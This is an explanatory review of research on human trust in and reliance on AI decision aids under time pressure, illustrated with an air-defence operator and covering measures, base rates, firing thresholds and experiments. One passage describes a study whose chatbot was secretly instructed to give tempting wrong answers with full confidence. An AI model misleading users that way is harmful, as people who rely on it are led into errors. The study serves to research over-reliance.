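# Human trust in AI systems used under time pressure when lives are at stake

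## What is justified trust in a machine, and how is it measured?

Research on trust in automation belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. It began with autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers, and much of it now concerns AI. The practical question is when a person should act on a machine's recommendation. This is hardest to answer when the person has seconds or minutes to decide and a mistake can kill, as in air defence, targeting, flying and emergency medicine. The machine in these settings is often a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options but leaves the formal decision to a person. The person who acts on the output or approves it is called the operator.

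One such operator is on duty at an air-defence battery at night. The radar picks up an unknown aircraft heading for a city. The aircraft does not answer a request to identify itself, and the battery's AI labels it hostile. The operator has about forty seconds to decide whether to fire. Nothing launches until the operator approves, an arrangement engineers call a human in the loop.

In ordinary speech, "trust" could refer to several things in those forty seconds. Here, trust is the operator's attitude to the AI, some degree of confidence that it will help when the outcome is uncertain and an error could be fatal. Reliance is what the operator does about the label, whether firing because of it or setting it aside, regardless of how the operator feels. Trustworthiness is how often the AI is right about aircraft of this kind in these conditions, which doesn't depend on the operator. Trust is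 justified (researchers also say calibrated) when it matches the AI's trustworthiness. An operator who fires on an airliner because of the label has over-relied, and one who dismisses the label when the aircraft is a bomber has under-relied.

### An attitude, an action and a track record

These distinctions come largely from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), whose definition of trust is used in much later work. Researchers had previously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of depending on someone. Lee and See separated these ideas using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. At the battery, the operator believes that the AI identified last week's aircraft correctly, feels confident in it, intends to follow its labels, and fires. Trust is the attitude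 and reliance is the behaviour. Whether trust leads to reliance also depends on factors such as workload, the operator's confidence in their own judgement and the effort of using the machine. For example, Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have enough time to engage it.

People may also rely on advice from a source they distrust. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. An operator with forty seconds and no other source of information may be in that position every night. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) go furthest, arguing in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance once time limits, perceived risk or self-confidence are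 involved. Hearing that crews trust a system therefore tells a commander little about how they will use it.

Lee and See describe the match between trust and trustworthiness in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how well a person's overall level of trust fits what the machine can do; too much is overtrust, and too little is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or to the machine as a whole. Suppose the battery's AI is right in 95% of the labels it gives to ballistic missiles, 55% of those it gives to small drones, and 80% of all its labels over a typical month. An operator who puts 80% confidence in every label is well calibrated on average but misjudges nearly every case, being too wary with missiles and much too ready to fire at drones. Trust should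 also be specific in time. If jamming degrades the radar at two in the morning, justified trust falls then and recovers when the jamming stops.

Lee and See name three kinds of information on which an operator can base trust: performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). An AI built to recognise fighter jets may have an excellent record until the first drones arrive. Knowing its purpose gives the operator some warning that it may fail then, which the record alone does not. This fits Lee and See's broader observation that trust with several bases tends to be sturdier than trust with one.

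Trusting a machine more or less than its capabilities warrant does harm. Lee and See describe how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

### Where trust comes from

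Two operators can differ greatly in how much they trust the same console. In *Trust in automation* (2015), Hoff and Bashir reviewed 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013, containing 127 experiments, and sorted the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Zhang and colleagues, who applied the model to automated vehicles, list culture, age and gender among the influences on it. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. Pearson and colleagues (2016) studied workload and perceived risk as situational factors, and the forty-second limit at the battery also belongs in this layer. Learned trust comes from experience, including what the operator has heard about the system before using it.

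A person's disposition matters most when they have little else to judge by, and matters less as they gain experience. A new operator's reaction to the label on a first shift therefore probably depends more on their temperament and what they have heard in the barracks than on anything the AI has done.

People inclined to trust automation may be better at catching its failures than sceptics are. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a questionnaire to separate people with a high tendency towards complacency about automation from people with a low one, then had both groups monitor automation of constant reliability. The high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine in front of them. This is one result from one laboratory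 task, so it would be rash to base a battery's recruitment policy on it, but it is a good reason not to treat a trusting temperament as a defect.

### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

Two habits of mind behind misplaced reliance are automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which the operator acts on wrong advice, such as firing on an airliner the AI has labelled hostile without looking at its altitude or route. It also leads to errors of omission, in which the operator misses what the machine did not flag, such as a second aircraft that comes in low and gets no label. Complacency is checking the machine less often than its reliability warrants, usually because other work competes for attention. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, had a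 whole day to compare the ship's position with another source and did not do so.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the experimental work, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), argued that complacency and automation bias both depend on where people direct their attention, and so are overlapping products of similar processes. They found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency. On this account, the problem has less to do with laziness or gullibility than the words "complacency" and "bias" suggest. An operator with six aircraft on the screen has to take attention from somewhere, and as long as the machine is working, it is sensible to take it from a task the machine already handles well.

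Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject or discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the advice is at least as good as a person's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, lists algorithm aversion and confidence in one's own ability among the reasons people fail to use good advice. The standard reference is a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. However, Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, which they called algorithm appreciation.

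These terms describe tendencies, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance describe outcomes. One mistaken shot does not prove automation bias, because the operator may have checked all the available information and found that it supported the same wrong conclusion.

### Asking people how much they trust

Checking whether the crews at the battery trust the AI about the right amount requires a way to measure their trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods into self-report, behaviour and physiology, including heart, skin and brain recordings. Most studies use self-report, which means asking people how much they trust the system.

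Jian, Bisantz and colleagues introduced the best-known questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and the published version appeared in 2000. They statistically grouped words that people associate with trust and arrived at twelve statements for users to rate, including "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". They treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, which is why many people who administer the questionnaire combine the answers into a single score.

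The scale is popular but has weaknesses. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for research on robots, note in *Trust in Automation* (2025) that the developers tested single words but used full statements in the final scale, and never reported how they got from one to the other. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original version skews answers towards the positive end, so a high score may partly be a product of the questionnaire. Trust and distrust also do not seem to be opposite ends of a single line. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and the answers fell into two factors, trust and distrust. An operator might well score fairly high on both, for example by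 relying on the AI for missiles but watching it closely for drones, and a single total would make this look like moderate trust.

Trust scores also predict behavior only weakly. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed correlations between people's reported trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found them quite low on average. In experiments that raised the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, found a somewhat stronger correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed its recommendation. That correlation still accounts for only about 18% of the variation in following advice. According to *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under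 Conditions of Risk* (2026), a synthesis of studies in risky settings, drops in reported trust do not consistently bring matching drops in reliance.

Behaviour is also an incomplete measure of trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that two people can make the same decision to rely on a machine when one has a high opinion of it and the other a low one. One operator may fire because the label seems convincing and another because there is nothing better to go on, but a log file would show two identical launches. The usual advice, which *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) repeats for hospitals, is to collect both behavioural data and self-reports. For life-and-death decisions, though, behaviour has to count for more, because the operator's action determines whether a missile is launched.

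### Counting what people do

The crudest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which the operator's final answer matches the machine's. It overstates the machine's influence because it includes cases where the operator would have reached the same answer alone. The switching rate excludes those cases. Experimenters record an operator's first answer, show the machine's advice, record a second answer, and count how often operators switch when the advice contradicts their first answer.

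For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the operator first estimates a 30% chance that the aircraft is hostile, the AI displays 90%, and the operator settles on 75%. The operator has moved 45 of the 60 points between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It is above 1 when the operator overshoots the advice and below 0 when the operator moves away from it.

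None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was any good. A switching rate of 90% is splendid with an excellent machine and alarming with a poor one. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two ratios, and each covers one way of being right:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, the share in which the person adopted the advice.
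- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the person's first answer and the advice agree. If the operator thinks "hostile", the AI says "hostile" and the operator fires, an observer can't tell whether the operator followed the AI or their own judgement.

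They tried the ratios on 200 people recruited online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant judged 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict after each first answer, and could then revise. The experimenters picked the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Among participants who saw the verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. These participants mostly stuck to their own view, so they rejected most of the bad advice but also most of the good advice. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after.

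These levels vary a good deal from task to task. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who were given no explanations overrode wrong advice only 40% of the time. This figure is not strictly comparable because it covers all trials with wrong advice, not just those in which the participant began with a right answer. Neither experiment put anyone in danger. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, mostly crowd workers, so the typical numbers may not apply to soldiers, whom other researchers have tested separately.

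### One hundred disagreements

A made-up case shows how the two ratios work together. An operator and an AI each judge whether something is hostile or harmless, and over some months the operator's first answer differs from the AI's 100 times. Since only two answers are possible, either the operator or the AI must be right each time. The AI is right in 60 of these cases and the operator in 40.

| | Operator adopts the advice | Operator keeps the first answer | Total |
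|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, operator at first wrong | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| AI wrong, operator at first right | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Relative AI reliance is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. The operator ends up right in 45 + 10 = 55 cases. Always following the AI would have been right in 60, so in these 100 cases the battery would have done better without the operator's judgement. The table contains 30 cases of over-reliance and 15 of under-reliance, so trying to reduce only one kind of error would miss part of the problem.

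The operator adopted 75% of the right advice and also 75% of the wrong advice. In other words, the decision to adopt had no connection with whether the advice was correct. Schoeffer and colleagues derive what must follow. If the AI is right with frequency *q* and a person follows it with frequency *a* regardless of its correctness, the expected accuracy is

*a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *q*)

which here gives 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. For any AI that does better than chance this value never exceeds *q*. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad can at best equal the machine, by following it every time, and each override drags the expected result down.

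The switching rate alone would not have shown this. Someone who adopts 75 of the 100 recommendations could take all 60 right ones and only 15 wrong ones, and finish with 85 right answers. Another operator with the same switching rate could take all 40 wrong ones and only 35 right ones, and finish with 35 right answers. The operator beats the AI when overriding it saves more right answers than it throws away. The operator in the table throws away 15, and so would have to keep a correct first answer in at least 16 of the 40 cases where the AI is wrong, instead of 10.

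Sometimes no amount of skill lets a person tell when the machine is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person can learn, from random ones. Against purely random errors, the best policy is to follow whichever of the two, person or machine, does better on average. Overriding individual labels helps only if the wrong ones can be recognized, for instance because they cluster among small drones in rain.

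Researchers also define "over-reliance" differently. Schemmer and colleagues apply the term case by case, as the count above does. Schoeffer and colleagues apply it to totals, so a person over-relies when the share of advice followed is higher than the share that is right. By that definition, the operator, who followed 75% of advice that was 60% right, only over-relies. The diagnosis leaves out the 15 good recommendations that the operator did not follow. Raees and Papangelis found three competing schemes in their 22 studies and concluded that researchers have not yet agreed on measures. Comparing rates of over-reliance across papers therefore requires checking the denominators first.

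A more awkward problem for time-critical work is that both ratios require a first answer, given before the person sees the advice. Of the 22 studies, 20 collected one. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions have no such stage, and that people who commit to a first answer may then stick to it. At the battery, the label appears together with the aircraft, so operators give no first answer. Researchers can still count how often operators follow right and wrong labels, but they cannot tell what the operators would have done without the label. Time pressure also shifts all of these measures.

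### How often a flag is right, and when to act on it

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI's accuracy is known. But operators and their commanders often misjudge it, because the advertised figure doesn't measure how likely the output on the screen is to be correct.

Suppose 1,000 unknown aircraft pass the battery in a year and 100 of them are hostile. The AI flags 95% of the hostile aircraft and mistakenly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

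| | AI flags it | AI does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

Although the AI catches 95% of all threats, only 95 of its 185 flags, or 51%, are right. Harmless aircraft are nine times as common as hostile ones, so a small error rate among them produces almost as many flags as the real threats do. The absence of a flag is far more informative, because only 5 of the 815 unflagged aircraft are hostile, fewer than one in a hundred. An operator who hears "95%" and gives every flag that much confidence trusts the flags far too much, but 95% confidence that an unflagged aircraft is harmless would be slightly too low.

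The share of hostile aircraft in the traffic, called the base rate, can change overnight even if the software doesn't. If 10 aircraft in 1,000 are hostile, about 9% of the flags are right, compared with about 90% if 500 are hostile. Experience from a quiet year is therefore a poor guide to the first week of a war, and relying on experience from that week during a ceasefire is dangerous because a larger share of the flags will be wrong.

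Does a 51% chance justify firing? That depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the flagged aircraft is hostile, *W* the cost of shooting down a harmless one, and *M* the cost of letting a hostile one through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, because it goes wrong only if the aircraft is harmless. Holding has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Firing is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as

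*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the chance that a flagged aircraft is hostile is just above it. If shooting down a harmless aircraft is three times as bad as missing a hostile one, the threshold rises to 75% and the operator should hold fire. If a miss is four times as bad, perhaps because the battery protects a crowded hospital, the threshold falls to 20% and the operator should fire, even though nearly half of such shots will hit something harmless. Any rule for when to fire implies a ratio between *W* and *M*, even if nobody has written it down.

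Accuracy is also a limited measure because it ignores how serious each error is. In the 100 disagreements, every error counted the same. If in most of the operator's 45 errors the operator held fire needlessly, and most of the AI's 40 errors would have been shots at airliners, it might be better to keep the operator despite the lower score.

An operator with evidence of their own can do better than rely on the flag alone. Before the flag, the odds that an aircraft is hostile are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A flag is 9.5 times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a harmless one, which brings the odds to about 1.06 to 1, the same 51%. Suppose the operator then notices that the aircraft is climbing along a civil air route, which is four times as common among harmless aircraft as among hostile ones. The odds fall to about 0.26 to 1, a probability of 21%. If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire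 are equally harmful, the operator should now hold fire. With the hospital behind the battery, the operator should still fire, because 21% is one percentage point above the threshold for that case.

The calculation is valid only if the AI has not already used the same information as the operator. If its label took the route and the climb into account, an operator who adjusts for them again counts the evidence twice and ends up too sceptical. The operator therefore needs to know what information went into the label as well as how often it is right. The formula also leaves out a third option, which is to wait for more data. Waiting is useful whenever another ten seconds of radar data could move *p* across the threshold, but the risk of waiting depends on how close the aircraft already is.

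## What does time pressure do to the way people use a machine's advice?

The operator at the battery can wait for more radar data until the forty seconds run out, but must then decide whether to fire or hold on whatever evidence has come in. Researchers generally expect people in this position to rely more on the machine's advice. Several experiments have found an increase, though it tends to be small, and others have found none. Relying more on the machine isn't necessarily harmful, because haste also worsens people's own judgement, which gives them good reason to take more advice.

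### The first experiments

Research on this began with simple automated aids, well before current AI. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an automated aid, and varied the time allowed and the aid's reliability. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved the combined performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

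Rice and Keller published a related experiment in the same year. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with enough time relied too little on a highly reliable aid. They tended to ignore it and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did as well as the aid alone or better. In the 2013 experiment, the benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find, as one would expect, since people need less help with those.

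People who learn to follow a machine's advice under time pressure can keep doing so after the pressure is gone. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students searched for targets with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had worked under time pressure in the first session kept following the aid in the second, even when they had time to overrule it. This habit served them well because the aid was so accurate. But an operator who formed it during a busy week would be worse off if jamming later degraded the aid's radar.

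People under time pressure can use a machine more without thinking less. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart and colleagues (2009) found that people doing a strike-planning task used the automation more often as time grew short, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

### Less checking and narrower attention

Most obviously, a deadline can cut short people's checks of the machine's advice. Detecting this requires recording what people look at as well as what they answer. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) recorded both in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, a study of 45 novices who searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. After a brief glimpse of the whole bag, participants could see only a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the computer recorded how much of each image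 they had uncovered. One group had five seconds per bag and the other had ten. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag held a threat.

The hurried group stopped searching sooner, especially on harmless bags, where a full search takes longest. Their accuracy was 83.7%, against 90.4% for the group with ten seconds, and missed weapons accounted for most of the gap. The aid also led people to stop searching harmless bags earlier, but the hurried group depended on it no more than the group with ten seconds did.

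The same experiment shows attention narrowing. Seventy percent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image, and participants came to expect them there. With ten seconds, they were equally good at finding weapons everywhere, but with five they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in the usual quarter. This happened with or without the aid, so not every hurried oversight comes from trust in a machine. An operator at the battery who is short of time may miss an aircraft coming from an unusual direction even if the AI is switched off.

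Time pressure did not make these people rely on the aid more, although it had in Rice and Keller's work. To explain the difference, Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used much tighter time limits, and that their own aid was mediocre. People were slightly more accurate without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%). The deadline lowered their performance from clearly better than the aid's to about the same, so they had little to gain by deferring to it.

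In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical task. According to a summary by Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, hurried people with a highly reliable aid searched less of the image, but the aid made up for the accuracy they would have lost by hurrying. Deadlines therefore do reduce checking, but how much accuracy suffers depends on the aid.

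### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first figure or answer one sees. Someone who sees the machine's answer first starts from there and adjusts, which takes time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies with different results. In a study by Rastogi and colleagues, people predicted students' performance with AI help, and those with less time stayed closer to the AI's answer. In an experiment on consumer prices, time pressure made no significant difference to anchoring.

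If anchoring plays a role, it should matter whether people get the advice before or after they look for themselves. Rieger and Manzey tested each order in a separate luggage-screening experiment in 2022, giving people 4.5 or 9 seconds per bag. When the advice came first, time pressure lowered accuracy with or without an aid. When it came second, time pressure lowered accuracy only for people without an aid. This comparison is weaker than one made within a single experiment. Neither experiment reproduced the favorable 2009 result, since time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

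Time can also run short at different stages of a decision, which Cao and colleagues investigated in 2023. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance crews, summarizes such research as showing that people rely more on the AI's suggestions when they have little time to look at a case beforehand, and that people with enough time afterward weigh the suggestions better and follow them blindly less often. At the battery, giving the operator more time for one stage leaves less for the other, because every second spent forming a view before seeing the label comes out of the time for judging it.

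### Ten seconds per slide

Most of this work used students or other novices, but Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, including 25 pathologists. More than half had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, which helps determine whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable. They first did this without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

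The deadline raised the average weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues used a modified version of the measure, which stays between 0 and 1:

movement from first estimate ÷ (movement from first estimate + remaining distance to the advice)

The formula ignores whether a person moved toward the advice or away from it. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and the pathologist's final estimate is 10%. The ordinary weight of advice would be −0.25, because the pathologist moved away from the AI. The modified one is 10 ÷ (10 + 50), or 0.17, which looks like slight reliance. The first estimates were two weeks old, so the formula also counts ordinary inconsistency as movement. A separate statistical model that accounts for direction showed a similar shift, so the increase is probably real, but it is modest. The AI's weight rose from 0.41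 to 0.48, and the weight of the person's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

Rosbach and colleagues describe the experts' shift towards the AI's figure as anchoring, but the results fit a rational use of advice equally well. The experts gave the AI's figure close to half the weight, both with and without time pressure. As Rosbach and colleagues note, about half is generally a rational weight to give an independent adviser, and people usually give about 30%.

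On average, the pathologists were more accurate with the AI, whether or not they had a deadline. Working alone, they missed the true percentage by 13.6 points without a deadline and 15.3 with one. With the AI, they missed by 11.7 and 12.2 points, so they did better with the AI under a deadline than alone without one.

Rosbach and colleagues counted how often someone who had been on the correct side of a 25% cut-off, which matters for the genetic test, switched to the wrong side after the AI gave wrong advice. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments without the deadline and 19 of 280 with it. The average error in those cases was 19.4 points without the deadline and 27.8 with it. Time pressure may therefore make the mistakes bigger without making them more common, though 19 cases on each side are too few to be sure.

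### When more reliance is the right response

Suppose the battery's AI identifies 80% of aircraft correctly. An operator working alone gets 90% right with several minutes to study the track, but only 65% right in forty seconds. If *q* is the AI's accuracy, *h* is the operator's, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the AI is right when the two disagree is

*q*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *q*)]

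With several minutes to decide, the AI is right in 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, of disagreements. With forty seconds, it is right in 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.13), or 68%. An operator with no other clue about who is mistaken should therefore go from usually overruling the AI to usually following it. A log would record a steep rise in reliance under pressure, and the operator would be right to rely on the AI more. These percentages assume that the AI's and operator's mistakes are unrelated, but even without that assumption, the AI is right in more of the disagreements than the operator whenever *q* is greater than *h*. As before, the decision to fire would shift if one kind of error were worse than the other.

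In a face-matching experiment, Hua and colleagues asked 129 people recruited online to judge whether two photographs showed the same face. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer from a simulated face-recognition system, and then answered again. The experimenters had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

Participants changed 14.8% of their answers after seeing the faces for ten seconds and 17.7% after seeing them for two, an increase of about a fifth. Going by the reported averages, their first answers were also wrong more often, about 32% of the time at ten seconds and 37% at two, an increase of about 15%. Having more mistakes to correct could therefore account for most of the extra switching, which is how Hua and colleagues explain it too. The system's advice improved accuracy more under time pressure,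 but final answers were still only 77.6% to 79.8% correct. At every viewing time, people would have done much better by always accepting the system's verdict.

Hua and colleagues found no significant increase in how often people accepted the system's errors under greater time pressure. However, the system made only two errors in each block of 26 pairs, and on those pairs accuracy fell after the advice by 31% in the ten-second condition and 44% in the two-second condition, so time pressure may still have had a harmful effect. An earlier run with an easier set of faces had found the same overall pattern but no significant effects. People's confidence in their own answers did predict whether they switched. They changed about a third of the answers they had called guesses and about 7% of those they were definite about, and these proportions were almost the same whether the system was right or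 wrong.

The four mechanisms can operate together, but they should leave different traces:

| What haste does | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Cuts checking short | People with an aid look at less of the evidence, and miss more of what the aid does not flag |
| Strengthens anchoring | Answers end up closer to the advice when people see it before their own look than when they see it after |
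| Narrows attention | Errors gather in unexpected places, with or without an aid |
| Makes delegation sensible | Reliance rises where the person's accuracy has dropped relative to the machine's, and final accuracy is better than it would have been without the rise |

To tell them apart, an experiment must collect a first answer under the same deadline, record what the person looked at, use aids of differing quality, and include plenty of wrong advice. The last requirement is a problem because an aid that is often wrong is no longer realistic. None of the experiments described here meets all four requirements.

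### A chatbot that was secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that quickly bring to mind a tempting but wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random and with equal confidence. In Study 1, people who consulted it adopted its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

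Study 2 had 485 participants, some from a university laboratory and most recruited online. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit. Some popular accounts of the paper report that the limit made people accept wrong answers more often, while others report that it only lowered accuracy.

In a study by Shaw and Nave, people worked on puzzles with a chatbot available, either with no time limit or with thirty seconds per puzzle. Among people who consulted the chatbot, 74.6% followed its wrong answers without a limit and 72.3% with one. The share who followed its right answers fell more, from 80.3% to 67.4%, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.102). Some people may have run out of time, because they had to read the puzzle, type a question and read the reply within thirty seconds, and Shaw and Nave scored a timeout as a wrong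 answer. With the time limit, overall accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was available fell from 51.9% to 38.9%.

The first version probably comes from a later analysis that pools all three of the paper's studies. It takes the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, and compares how often they adopted the wrong answer (surrender) with how often they overrode it with the right one. By that comparison, time pressure increased surrender, with an odds ratio of 3.19 (p = 0.044) and a wide confidence interval, from 1.03 to 9.88. This is mainly because successful overrides fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. Failed overrides, in which people resisted the chatbot but still got the puzzle wrong, rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. Hurried people therefore followed the chatbot's wrong answers only about 4 points more often, but they were worse at finding the right answer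 when they resisted. (The pooled shares imply that hurried people followed about 80% of the wrong answers, while Study 2 reports 72.3%, so the two analyses must treat some trials differently, perhaps the timeouts.)

Even this chatbot seems to have helped people who were short of time. People who used it no more than once scored 51.5% without the time limit and 34.0% with it. Those who used it at least twice averaged about 50% without the limit and 42% with it, assuming its right and wrong answers came up equally often. Advice that is right half the time adds nothing for someone who scores 51.5% alone, but it helps someone who scores 34%. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern fits Shaw's remark in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that surrender is not inherently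 negative and that the key issue is calibration.

### A deadline is only part of the pressure

An air-defence operator may have forty seconds to decide, with a city to protect, six aircraft on the screen, a racing heart and ten hours of the shift already worked. People call all of this "pressure", but the experiments reproduce little beyond the time limit.

Studies impose time pressure in different ways. Hua and colleagues limited how long people could look but not how long they could take to answer. Rosbach and colleagues put a countdown on each image, though they acknowledge that pathologists at work feel hurried by the number of cases waiting, not by a time limit on each one. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 freelance programmers either one hour or four to build a web application with AI tools. They estimated the share of work steps that the AI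 saved each person, which averaged 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018). This result is better evidence for their measure than for the effect of time pressure, because they were testing the measure and took it as established that time pressure increases reliance. For that they cite, among others, Swaroop and colleagues, who study how to adapt assistance to the user, and Haduong and Smith, who study pressure together with explanations.

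*Workload* is how much a person has to handle at once. A deadline often raises it, and *UAV Reliability and Time Pressure Effects on Performance and Workload* (Liu et al., 2017) cites drone research in which the extra workload then lowered performance. But either can occur without the other. Padmakumar and colleagues' programmers reported almost the same mental load with one hour (3.63) as with four (3.56), and an operator with six aircraft on the screen may be overloaded with no deadline. Studies in which people sort bags, faces or tissue images one at a time don't test the effect of handling several things at once, even though competition for attention is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency.

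High stakes may have the opposite effect of a deadline. In Shaw and Nave's third study, 450 people either worked as before or received immediate feedback on each answer, plus 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right one. The share of wrong chatbot answers that people overrode was 20.0% without the rewards and feedback and 42.3% with them. Because the two came together, it is unclear which caused the increase, and the stakes were far lower than when lives are at risk. Still, an operator who dreads a mistake might check more carefully than a volunteer with the same amount of time.

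The effect of acute stress is harder to predict. *From 911 to Hospital* warns that stress can lead people to reject correct solutions, delay decisions or fall back on rules of thumb, so it could produce under-reliance as easily as over-reliance. Researchers can induce stress separately from other pressures. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf used the Trier Social Stress Test, in which volunteers speak and do mental arithmetic before an unsmiling panel. They varied a cash incentive independently. Fatigue also needs its own experiments, such as Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (2011). Adding up the separate effects would be guesswork, because some may cancel out.

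### From online volunteers to trained crews

A 30-second puzzle can show that a mechanism exists, but not how large its effect would be in an air-defence crew. If people under time pressure lose accuracy faster than they lose the ability to read a machine's verdict, that is likely to hold for soldiers as well. But Shaw and Nave chose puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and had the chatbot recommend it. Their participants had used the chatbot for only a few minutes and had no colleague to consult or second instrument to check. A crew normally has more experience with its system, has colleagues and other instruments to turn to, and has drilled the forty-second decision many times.

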